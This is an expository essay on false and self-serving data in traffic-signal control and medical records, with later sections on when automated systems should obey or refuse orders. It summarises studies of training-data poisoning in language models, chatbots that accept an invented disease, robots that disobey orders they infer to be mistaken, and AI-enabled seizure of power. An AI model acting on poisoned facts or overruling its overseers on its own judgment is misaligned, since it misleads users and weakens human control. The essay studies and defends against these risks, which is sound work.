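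Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, examined how much damage one car could do by reporting a false position and speed. A busy junction has over 100 vehicles, so a single car should hardly matter. But in 873 snapshots of simulated traffic in which every car was connected, the most harmful false report raised total delay by 68.1% on average. Since I-SIG normally leaves 73.4% of the original delay, the result is 0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234, or 23.4% more delay than without I-SIG. (This combines a field result with a simulated one, so it is approximate.)

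The cause was that I-SIG plans only two stages ahead, which gives each movement one green per plan. Its developers chose that limit because the software has to finish each plan within the shortest green, usually 5 to 7 seconds, and the roadside computers of the time were slow. I-SIG first picks the plans that leave the fewest cars unserved, then compares their delays. A car that seems likely to arrive very late can therefore extend a green while everyone on the other roads waits.

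When the data was accurate, the shortcut of planning fewer stages added only 6.5% to total delay compared with planning five. With five stages, the software can leave a late-arriving car for a later green light, and the average increase in delay from one false car fell to 11.5%.

I-SIG had another weakness while some cars lacked radios, because it had to estimate where those cars were. It took the farthest stopped car with a radio as the end of the queue and assumed that other cars filled the space in front, at 6.56 metres each. A car that falsely claimed to be standing 200 metres back could add about 30 nonexistent cars to the estimate.

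Planning further ahead didn't fix this. Chen and colleagues ran hour-long simulations of a real junction, using traffic counts from video and sending false reports throughout. Even with five-stage planning, the false reports raised total delay by 133% to 193%, depending on how many cars had radios. The software could now keep postponing real cars, and left-turning cars overflowed their lane and blocked the road behind them. During the jam in one run, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

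### Less knowledge, and a selfish motive

Chen and colleagues had I-SIG's source code, which most attackers wouldn't have for a commercial system. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) assumed an attacker who could only observe the cars' messages and the lights. They trained a simple statistical model on 30 hours of simulated traffic to imitate I-SIG. The model imitated it closely enough to run the junction itself with only 1.5% more delay.

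When the researchers used the imitation to choose false reports, one false car at a time raised total delay by 19%, and up to ten raised it by 23%. Secrecy may therefore offer some protection, but not enough to rely on. The two studies simulated different junctions, which may also explain part of the difference from 68.1%.

In both studies the attacker wanted to sabotage the system, but people who distort data usually want something for themselves. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) simulated 493 cars on Monaco's road network, where controllers trained by reinforcement learning ran the signals. Thirty of the cars colluded. Each could report itself as up to ten cars, and the group learned by trial and error when doing so helped them.

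The colluders' average wait fell from 15.3 seconds to 1.2, while everyone else's rose from 25.3 to 40.9. Over a whole trip, each colluder saved about 14 seconds and each of the other 463 drivers lost about 16. So the other drivers together lost roughly 18 seconds for every second the colluders gained, though the other drivers' losses varied a lot between runs. This resembles the taxi firm's double registration, except that the colluders used cars instead of accounts.

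The gain per colluder shrank as the group grew. The learning was also slow, and Qu and colleagues estimate that 1,000 rounds would take at least a year on real roads. They suggest updating controllers often, so that what the colluders have learned goes out of date.

### Signal controllers since 2018

The US government had proposed requiring radios in all new cars, but Chen and colleagues expected that even with this requirement, it would take 25 to 30 years for 95% of vehicles to have them. Regulators withdrew the proposal in 2023. A controller that relies on these messages will therefore have to estimate the positions of many cars for the foreseeable future, and the worst jams were possible because the controller had to make such estimates. The US has also moved the messages to a different radio technology, but this does not prevent a car from reporting a false position.

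Most signals still get their data from detectors in the road or from cameras, which a passing car can't easily fool. But the controller also has to trust whatever relays their readings. Gao and Liu (2026), in *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers*, studied three controllers with public source code, two of which had run at real junctions, in Helsinki and Orlando. They found 17 flaws. Anyone who could reach the network could trigger four of them without a password, and someone with permission only to send detector readings could trigger another four.

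One of those four breached a safety limit. In the software from Helsinki, ordinary detector readings led to green lights for two conflicting movements at the same time, because the code read a table of safety gaps in the wrong order. The researchers tested the software without a conflict monitor, which should catch conflicting greens. Data can therefore steer the choice among permitted actions and also defeat a constraint that depends on the same faulty software.

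### Diagnoses that pay

People can also have a reason to skew the data in medical records. In the US, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays private insurers more for members with more serious diagnoses. Doctors record diagnoses as codes, and insurers can search old notes for more codes to add. The economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton estimated in 2020 that this raised members' risk scores by 6% to 16% above what the same people would have had in the government-run plan. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, estimated the extra cost at about $40 billion for 2025.

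Much of this isn't fraud, since an insurer may be recording a real illness that a doctor had no reason to code. In other cases, the government has alleged that the diagnoses were unsupported. In 2023, the insurer Cigna agreed to pay $172 million to settle allegations, including that it reported serious conditions after home visits where nobody had done the tests needed to diagnose them.

The people who add these codes are probably thinking about payment, not a hospital's ranking tool, but the tool uses the same record. Suppose it adds two points for each chronic illness, and two equally sick patients each have four on record. If one patient's insurer searches old notes and adds codes for two more, that patient scores 12 and ranks above the other, who still scores 8.

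### Medical models and the text they learn from

A language model's training data comes from far more people than a patient's record does, and the developer doesn't know most of them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. Experts can't realistically read enough of the training text to prevent this, according to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*.

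A hospital might instead question the finished model about the facts that matter most. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, give a reason to doubt that this is enough. They trained eight fairly small models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. Asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. The researchers then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cities in a game. This selected the false capital only 3% to 21% of the time, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than with models trained on true statements.

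The opposite mismatch, in which a model states the true fact but acts on the false one, is more worrying for a hospital. With fewer false statements, two of the smallest models still gave the right capital for some countries when asked directly. But in one of those models, these countries accounted for 26 of the 63 decisions that switched from the true capital to the false one. The experiment used geography, and facts about drug doses may behave differently. Still, it suggests that developers should test a model's decisions as well as its answers to factual questions.

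People may be able to influence a chatbot just by publishing web pages. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. All three conditions have links to stem cell treatment, so these providers have a commercial interest in what the chatbots recommend.

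Swedish researchers invented a disease, with symptoms and scientific papers, and chatbots accepted it as real, according to ta3's Slovak television report *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026). The American Council on Science and Health's *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026) adds that the disease made its way into the scientific literature, even though the invented material mentioned a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. False statements can mislead an AI system without the hidden instructions used in prompt injection.

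### Why a signature does not settle the matter

Chen et al. and Huang et al. both assumed that the false car had a valid certificate and signed its messages correctly. Similarly, a real doctor may sign a doubtful diagnosis. Knowing the source settles much more about an order than about a report. An order is genuine if the right person gives it, but a report from the right car can still be false, and one from a stranger can be true.

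Even accurate values can mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses a standard dataset of false vehicle messages, some of which give the correct position and speed but are deliberately sent late. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 phones in a handcart along a nearly empty street in Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. The phones really were moving slowly along that street, but it was a mistake to infer that each one was in a car.

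A signature still lets the system reject reports from strangers and identify who sent a report that turns out to be false, but the system needs other evidence to tell whether a report is true.

### Comparing reports with independent evidence

A camera can check a car's reported position, but cameras see about 100 metres and the radios reach 300, so an attacker can report a fake car that is out of view. Shen, Wan and colleagues extended the check with a standard model of how people drive, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. At 15 metres a second, for example, a driver typically stays about 30 metres behind the car in front. A car with an empty road ahead should be driving at the speed limit, so a report that it has stopped there is suspicious.

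Their software ranks the connected cars by how far each report departs from what the cameras and the model imply. It then reruns I-SIG's calculation without each of the five most suspicious cars. If removing one would greatly reduce total delay, the software treats it as false. In simulations of the two weaknesses that Chen and colleagues had found, it caught these shares of the false reports:

| Cars with radios | Caught at 7% false alarms | Caught at 3% | Caught at 1% |
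|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 100% | 96.0% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 98.1% | 78.5% |
| 25% | 95.4% | 82.0% | 69.6% |

The 7% false-alarm rate applies to every signal decision. The simulated junction made roughly 60 to 125 decisions an hour, so it would raise four to nine false alarms an hour, and a city with 500 such junctions would have thousands. Since attacks are presumably rare, nearly all the alarms would be wrong. At a 1% false-alarm rate, each junction would raise about one false alarm an hour, but the software would miss up to 30% of the false reports.

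Many false alarms came from honest cars that had stopped in an empty lane, waiting to merge into the queue beside them. I-SIG added a queue that wasn't there, so removing the honest car reduced delay. Shen and colleagues suggest combining the results of several decisions before acting. The detector also worked with camera errors three times the normal size, and running it live instead of afterwards added at most five percentage points to the false-alarm rate. But these results cover only two kinds of false report. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes a simulator with 76 configurable attacks, which tracks how other vehicles react to each false message.

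A comparison is useful only if the attacker doesn't control both sides of it. Dasgupta, Hollis and colleagues (2021), in *An Innovative Attack Modelling and Attack Detection Approach*, simulated a junction where false cars gradually joined one road. A detector forecast the number of cars from recent data and raised an alarm if the forecast was too far out. The false cars began 400 seconds into the run, but the alarm didn't sound until about 1,750 seconds, more than 22 minutes later. The false traffic had grown slowly enough to become part of the data used to make the forecast. When the researchers added counts from the previous junction, which the attacker hadn't touched, the detector could flag the false traffic. They tested this on one simulated junction and didn't report a false-alarm rate.

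Medical data can also be checked against independent records. A laboratory result can support a diagnosis of diabetes, and a pharmacy record can show whether anyone treated it. For language models, Alber and colleagues checked answers against a database of established medical relationships. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. If a model produced 1,000 harmful passages, the filter would miss 81 and flag about 210 harmless ones. It would presumably do worse on treatments too new to be in the database.

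### Limiting what one source can do

A system can also limit the damage from false reports that it fails to detect. I-SIG did this in fully connected traffic by planning five stages, without identifying the false car. Using a median instead of an average can also make a system more resistant to false reports. The controller that Dasgupta and colleagues studied gives the next green light to the movement with the longest average wait. Suppose 10 real cars have each waited 60 seconds, and eight false cars report no wait. The average falls to 33 seconds, so the real cars may lose their green light. The median, or middle value, stays at 60 seconds, but it would fall to zero with 11 false cars.

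The median protects the junction only while false cars are a minority, so anyone who can pose as enough cars can defeat it. Qu and colleagues therefore recommend strict certification, but acknowledge that it conflicts with privacy. A limit on each source can also be too strict. The only car on a side street at three in the morning is a single unconfirmed source, but it still needs a green light eventually. Capping how long one report can extend a green light is safer than ignoring the report.

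### Records of where data came from

A record of origin lists who supplied each piece of data, when, and how anyone changed it afterwards. Readers can see from it who might have had a reason to distort the data, though not whether the data is true. In 2024, the US health department's inspector general found that diagnoses recorded only in insurers' health assessments and related searches of old notes accounted for an estimated $7.5 billion of Medicare payments for 2023. A hospital could have its ranking tool ignore such diagnoses until a treating doctor confirms them.

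Origin records also help with repairs. If a detector turns out to have been faulty since March, engineers can remove its readings and retrain the controller. Developers of language models have a harder job because they may not know who wrote a web page or which other pages copied it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking the origin of documents that a medical model retrieves while answering. This is easier because one answer may draw on a handful of documents instead of billions of pages.

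### Penalties for identified senders

Because a signature identifies the sender, an authority can punish false reports, and Shen and colleagues mention revoking the car's certificate as a penalty. With a false-alarm rate of 7%, a city that revoked certificates after a single alarm would penalise several honest cars an hour at every junction. Waiting for repeated alarms about the same car would be fairer, but cars change pseudonyms, which makes it harder to link repeated offences to one car.

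*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes a milder approach. Cars estimate a sender's distance from its radio signal and drop any report that doesn't fit the estimate, without penalising the sender. An earlier version included penalties, but noise in the distance estimates lowered trust in honest cars. Leaving out penalties seems right for automatic checks, since wrongly dropping one report does little harm. Penalties are better suited to insurers and hospitals, where investigators can examine the records and hear an explanation before imposing one.

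### True reports that still steer

The hardest cases involve no false data. Suppose a navigation app sends 200 drivers an hour down a side street to avoid a queue. Detectors count them correctly, and the controller gives the side street more green time. This makes the side street faster, so the app sends more drivers. The app's company has in effect changed the timing of the lights, although it has no access to them and may not have intended to change it.

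None of the defences against false data would stop this. Cameras would confirm that the cars are there, and each car counts once. It is also hard to say anyone has done wrong, since the drivers are taking the fastest route and the controller is serving the cars that arrive. Residents of the side street may still object. In 2018, Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour because navigation apps were sending so many commuters through them. A city could instead cap the side street's green time, though residents would then wait longer too. Either way, the city has to decide whose use of the street takes priority, which it can't do just by collecting more accurate data.

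Doctors face a similar temptation on behalf of their patients. In 2018, the US changed its rules for allocating donor hearts to give high priority to patients on a balloon pump, a device that helps a failing heart. Doctors then used the pumps much more often. The records accurately showed who had a pump, but some doctors may have chosen it partly to move their patients up the queue. Doing so would be unfair to other patients, as a false record would be, and could also expose the patient to an unnecessary procedure. The transplant network later tightened the criteria for pump patients. Ranking patients by measurements that treatment decisions can't easily change would weaken the incentive further, provided those measurements predict who will die without a transplant.

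## When should a verified order be refused, or an unverified one accepted?

A system that checks who sent each order and whether it has understood the order correctly can still make two errors. It may obey a properly identified person who is mistaken, under threat or abusing their position. It may also refuse someone who is entitled to give the order but can't prove their identity in time. Stronger identity checks don't prevent the first error, and they make the second more common.

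Obeying a verified order can be wrong and do serious harm, as happened in 2013 at the George Washington Bridge between New Jersey and New York. The bridge had three toll lanes reserved in the morning for traffic from the town of Fort Lee. One Monday in September, staff cut these to one on orders from senior officials at the Port Authority, which runs the bridge. Nobody doubted who the officials were. They and an aide to New Jersey's governor wanted to punish Fort Lee's mayor for not endorsing the governor's re-election, and had invented a traffic study to hide this. Queues jammed the town for four days, until the authority's executive director reopened the lanes. An automated lane controller that checked only logins and permissions would also have closed the lanes.

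Suppose an ambulance crew has to carry a dying patient in a spare vehicle whose certificate expired last night. The crew is entitled to a green light, but the junction wrongly rejects its request.

### How sure the system needs to be

A city can weigh the two mistakes with the calculation that sets a referral threshold in triage. Obeying a false order is like an unnecessary referral, and refusing a genuine one is like a missed emergency. If refusing a real ambulance is 500 times as bad as giving a fake one a green light, the system should accept any request whose chance of being genuine is above 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.2%. A siren and a call from the dispatcher would be more than enough evidence. An order to change the system's objective needs much stronger evidence. If obeying an impostor is 1,000 times as bad as making the real engineer wait until morning, the threshold is 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or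 about 99.9%.

But an unverified order is less likely to be genuine once people know the rule for accepting one. If a junction let through any vehicle with a siren, some drivers would buy sirens, just as some bought strobe lights. An exception therefore needs a limit on how often anyone can use it.

Coercion needs a different remedy, because a pharmacist held at gunpoint will still pass any identity check. CVS, a US pharmacy chain, fitted its Indianapolis shops with safes that open only after a delay, even for staff with the right code. The company reported a 70% fall in robberies at those shops. A delay would suit a change of objective, which can nearly always wait an hour, but not an emergency green light. Requiring a second person to approve the order also helps, if that person is somewhere else.

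### A machine that second-guesses its owner

A genuine order may still be a mistake. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied mathematically whether a robot, meaning any autonomous system, should disobey such an order. In their example, a self-driving car should give up control when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident.

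In their model, a human orders an action at each step and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Every action has features, such as the delay it causes on each road. Its value is the sum of those features, each multiplied by a weight. The human knows the weights and the robot doesn't, but both want the most valuable action. The human also makes mistakes. The probability that they order a particular action is proportional to

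exp(value of the action ÷ β)

When β is close to zero, the human almost always orders the best action. When β is very large, the orders are practically random.

A blindly obedient robot follows the latest order. A robot could instead estimate the weights from all the orders so far, then take the action that is best according to that estimate. Researchers call this estimation inverse reinforcement learning.

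Suppose an engineer chooses between the same two signal plans every day, and one is worth 2 points more than the other. With β at 2, the value in most of the paper's simulations, the engineer orders the better plan 73% of the time. An obedient controller loses 2 points on each of the other days, or 0.54 points a day on average. After 100 days, a controller that keeps count has recorded about 73 orders for one plan and 27 for the other, so it can work out which plan the engineer prefers and run it every day. From then on it disobeys only the mistaken orders, which are 27% of the total.

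Milli and colleagues proved that if a robot's model is right and it makes the best use of the evidence, it never does worse on average than an obedient robot, and it does better unless the human always gives the best order. All of the gain comes from disobeying, and the gain is eventually larger when the human errs more often, although the robot then learns more slowly because each order reveals less.

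The proof assumes that the robot's model includes every feature the human cares about. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if they had simply obeyed. Suppose a traffic-light controller considers only queues and delays, and an engineer orders it to hold an empty road at red because a crane is about to swing a steel beam over it. Queues and delays don't explain the order, so the controller treats it as a mistake and sends the next car under the beam. Robots with irrelevant extra features made a safer error. They obeyed more than they needed to at first, but still ended up with the full advantage over simple obedience.

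How the robot estimates the weights also matters. One simple method picks the weights that make the past orders most likely. A robot using it obeys the human's first order whenever any other robot that infers preferences from orders would, and the method doesn't require knowing how error-prone the human is. Milli and colleagues based a test on this property. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, but checks whether it would have followed each one as a first order. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them in the long run when none were.

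Blind obedience leads to worse outcomes, and much worse ones if the people giving orders are often wrong. But avoiding it requires a model of what people want that no city or hospital has. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

Their model also has only one human, whose preferences never change. If the day engineer always orders plan X and the night engineer always orders plan Y, a controller that attributes every order to one person will infer that this person is indecisive, and may overrule both engineers. A system that infers preferences therefore needs verified identities as much as an obedient one does. Inference would not have helped in Fort Lee either, because the model assumes that the human's aims are the right ones to serve. A controller that perfectly understood the officials'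 aim of jamming the town's traffic might have carried it out more efficiently.

### Five conditions for accepting an order

A system can go through a checklist instead of estimating anyone's preferences. *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (Scientific American, 2017) describes one that Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz programmed into a humanoid robot. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now, whether its role or its relationship to the speaker obliges it to, and whether doing it would break an ethical or other norm, for example by causing needless damage.

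The table applies these conditions to two orders. A verified surgeon tells a ranking tool to put the patient in bed 14 at the top of the scan list, and a verified police officer at a crash tells a signal controller to hold road A at red for ten minutes.

| Condition | Surgeon's order | Police officer's order |
|---|---|---|
| Knows how | Yes | Yes |
| Physically able | Yes | Yes, if the junction is online |
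| Able right now | Not while the patient is in the operating theatre | Once A's minimum green and yellow have finished |
| Speaker's role | Only if the surgeon still treats this patient | Yes at the crash, but perhaps not three junctions away |
| Breaks no norm | The patient has a pacemaker that the scanner could damage | The queue on A would stretch back over a railway crossing |

Both orders could pass the first four conditions and fail the last, but flatly refusing either would still be a poor response. The tool can tell the surgeon about the pacemaker and ask for a different scan. The controller can clear the crossing, stop traffic short of it, then hold road A at red and tell the officer why the change took a minute longer.

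The condition about the speaker's role covers a case that Briggs and Scheutz imagine. A caretaker robot is watching over an elderly woman asleep on a park bench when a passing prankster orders it to fetch a pizza. The robot knows how to do this and is able to, but it has no obligation to obey the prankster.

The checklist works only if the robot knows who is speaking and whether what they say is true. In Briggs and Scheutz's test, the robot stood near the edge of a table and refused to walk forward because it sensed no support ahead. When the person giving the order said, "I will catch you", the robot stepped off into their arms. The researchers acknowledge that a malicious person could have tricked it this way. A ranking tool that accepts "I've checked the pacemaker" from any surgeon has the same weakness, though people can at least use a log to find out later who made the claim.

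In another of their experiments, people told a robot to knock down three towers of cans. The robot had just said it was proud of building one of them. When it protested, eventually making a sobbing noise, 12 of 23 people left that tower standing. When it didn't protest, everyone had it knock the tower down. Objections can change people's minds, but the robot's protest contained no information about harm. A system in a hospital should give the surgeon a fact to check, such as the date of the pacemaker operation, and should not plead.

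### Breaking the glass

Hospitals use "break-glass" access to accept requests that their normal rules would refuse. US health-privacy rules require hospitals to have a procedure for getting into electronic records in an emergency.

In a typical case, a doctor tries to open the record of a patient who isn't theirs. The screen warns that the record is restricted and that somebody may review the access. The doctor chooses a reason from a list, often types their password again and gets in. The system logs the event and may alert the hospital's privacy office. The doctor has already logged in, so this procedure relaxes authorisation but not authentication. Some hospitals also keep emergency accounts for when the login system is down, with the passwords in a sealed envelope or a locked cabinet. Anyone with access to the envelope or cabinet could use these accounts, so staff should change the password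 after every use.

Doctors may need this exception far more often than its name suggests. In a 2006 study of a Norwegian hospital system's access logs, Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg found that staff used the exception roughly 295,000 times in one month. More than 40% of users relied on it, and they used it for over half of the patients whose records anyone opened. The reasons they gave were mostly preset or uninformative, and Røstad and Edsberg concluded that nobody could feasibly search a log of that size for misuse. At five minutes per entry, reviewing one month would take about 24,600 hours, or a month's work for about 160 people.

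The normal permissions in Norway evidently didn't match how staff looked after patients. When the same reason keeps recurring, the hospital should probably change the rule. Software can also do much of the reviewing. Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre reported in 2011 that they could explain over 94% of accesses in data from a Michigan hospital system by linking each one to an event such as an appointment. If the same share held for the Norwegian exceptions, about 17,700 a month would still need human review. An explained access can still be improper, since a doctor with an appointment may read far more than the appointment requires.

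People often misuse records out of curiosity. In 2011, UCLA's hospitals paid $865,500 to settle US government claims that staff had repeatedly looked at celebrity patients' records without a valid reason.

Exceptions that change what happens to a patient can do worse harm. Many hospitals keep drugs in electronic cabinets that normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order. Staff can override this in urgent cases. In 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville couldn't find a sedative under its brand name, used the override, typed two letters and took out a drug that paralyses the muscles. The patient, who needed the sedative only to stay calm during a scan, died. A jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide in 2022. The nurse had said that staff used overrides routinely at the time. When people use an exception every day, they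 stop paying attention to its warning.

Traffic signals have a rough equivalent. Many signal cabinets have a small locked door with a switch behind it, so that a police officer can run the lights by hand. One key often fits cabinets across an area, so officers can get in quickly, but the key does little to identify who used it. The conflict monitor keeps working during manual control, so even a thief with the key can't give conflicting roads a green light at the same time.

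For the ambulance with the expired certificate, a city could build something closer to the hospital version:

- The dispatcher requests the green on the crew's behalf and enters the number of the emergency call.
- The exception gives one ordinary green at each junction and expires within a minute. It can't cut short a pedestrian's crossing time or change any setting.
- Each vehicle can use it for one journey before somebody has to renew its certificate.
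- Someone compares every use with the dispatch records the next day.

Such a review is feasible if exceptions stay rare. A city with 100 a year could review them all in about 17 hours at ten minutes each. The city shouldn't allow an exception for changing the objective, because no patient dies if that change waits for a proper login.

### Refusing unlawful orders

None of this would have stopped the officials in Fort Lee, because they needed no exception. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, addresses orders like theirs. It argues that AI agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government, should be loyal to their principals only within the law. Such an agent would refuse to commit a crime or violate the constitution, whoever gave the order. The paper contrasts this agent with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its principal whenever it expects to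 get away with it.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about AI agents replacing government officials. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a government staffed by AI agents that obey such orders would lose that check. Punishing the people responsible afterwards is a weak substitute, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that anyone who wants to deploy an agent in government should first have to demonstrate that it follows the law.

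Older proposals for law-abiding machines assumed that programmers would translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can read statutes directly, and they expect future agents to look up the relevant law, keep track of changes to it and consult lawyers in hard cases. But a model that reads a law correctly may still not act on it, as the model that knowingly recommended a withdrawn drug showed.

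Fort Lee would have been one of the hard cases. The executive director who reopened the lanes wrote that he believed the closure broke federal and state law. A jury convicted two people involved of fraud, but the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions in 2020. It found that they had abused their power but had not committed federal fraud, because the scheme hadn't aimed to obtain money or property. An agent that refused only clear crimes might well have closed the lanes. The bridge's human staff did close them, so human employees aren't a dependable check either.

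O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent might sometimes take a legal risk, and they don't insist that it obey every law perfectly. They are also unsure whether the requirement to obey the law should extend beyond high-stakes settings. This leeway seems wise for a hospital, where an agent that refused everything of doubtful legality would stop work whenever two privacy rules appeared to conflict. It makes more sense for the agent to refuse clear violations and pass doubtful ones to a named person.

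### Putting human control first

Microsoft addresses the opposite danger, that a machine will overrule people. In September 2026, it released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page document meant to guide the development of its models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

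This is mostly compatible with refusing unlawful orders, since an agent can decline to act and still let people switch it off. The two principles conflict when an order to stop is harmful or illegal. A language model that drafts letters can nearly always stop safely, but a signal controller that stops leaves a junction flashing red, and an infusion pump that stops may deprive a patient of a drug that keeps their heart beating. An order to stop should therefore trigger a fallback that engineers have chosen in advance, such as a fixed-time plan for the lights, or an alarm and a handover to a nurse for the pump.

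Putting human control first also doesn't settle which humans should have it. People controlled Fort Lee's lanes all week, but the mayor and the drivers in the queue had no control over them.

### Power for whoever holds the top credential

Nguyen (2026), in *Who May Command?*, presses this point further. Nguyen runs the Boston Global Forum, a think tank, and writes that "a dictatorship may be perfectly human-in-command". Put as an argument, with one premise added from O’Keefe and colleagues, the objection goes like this:

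1. To make a system obey only the right people, its operators must tie an identity to every important action, keep full logs and be able to stop the system anywhere.
2. Somebody controls the keys, the permissions and the logs. They can direct the system, and can see who else has tried to.
3. The system can't distinguish a ruler who abuses this position from one who doesn't, because both hold a valid credential.
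4. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and technicians, some of whom refuse. Machines that reliably obey remove that obstacle.
5. Enforceable obedience therefore strengthens whoever holds the top credential and makes it easier to abuse power.

The premise about identity and logs is true of grave orders but too broad for other orders. A traffic junction has to verify that a vehicle is an ambulance, which it can do without identifying the driver. Ordinary cars already sign their messages under pseudonyms.

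Dividing authority among several key holders reduces the risk that someone who wrongly gains control of a key can change the system's objective. Suppose the road agency, the city council and an independent auditor each hold a key. Any two can change the objective, and any one can return the signals to the fixed-time plan. If each body has a 2% chance of falling into the wrong hands in a year, and these chances are independent, the risk of a wrongful change drops from 2% with a single key holder to about 0.12%. The risk of a wrongful return to the fixed plan rises to about 5.9%, which is tolerable because that plan is safe. But if one mayor appoints the heads of all three bodies, the chances are far from independent and dividing the keys gives little protection.

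The premise that a credential can't reveal abuse seems correct, and refusing unlawful orders only partly solves that problem. Nguyen argues that sophisticated autocracies act under law, so an agent could obey every statute and still serve a tyranny. Nguyen's test is whether the people who gave a ruler a mandate can see how the ruler uses it and revoke it. A signal controller can't check that, and a machine that judged which governments deserved obedience would itself be dangerous. Courts, elections and emergency powers that expire have to provide that accountability. An appeal also has to reach someone outside the chain of command. Fort Lee's mayor repeatedly contacted the Port Authority during the closure, and the officials behind it deliberately didn't reply.

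The premise about soldiers and clerks is the most worrying, because better technology makes it more true. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that, for much the same reason, a small group could use AI to seize power. It helps to limit what any order can do, whoever sends it. If no credential can be used to make traffic lights favour cars over ambulances, it matters less who holds the highest one.

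Leaving identity unchecked would favour people who can direct a system without leaving a trace, as the drug company behind Practice Fusion's alert did, so it wouldn't spread power more evenly either. Records can also be used against the powerful. The aide's email that it was "time for some traffic problems in Fort Lee" became central evidence of who had planned the closure. A log protects the public in this way only if the people it might incriminate can't delete it, so an outside body has to hold a copy.

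Nguyen similarly concludes that control mechanisms must be open to independent verification and legal challenge, and never held by a single authority. The essay gives no evidence that these principles work, and the independent layer it recommends belongs to an initiative Nguyen founded. Giving an auditor full logs also lets one more party see what everyone ordered. A city could reduce that risk by giving its auditor every change to objectives, constraints and permissions, but only a random sample of the other records. The auditor could then investigate a council that rewrites the rules without being able to track each ambulance driver.
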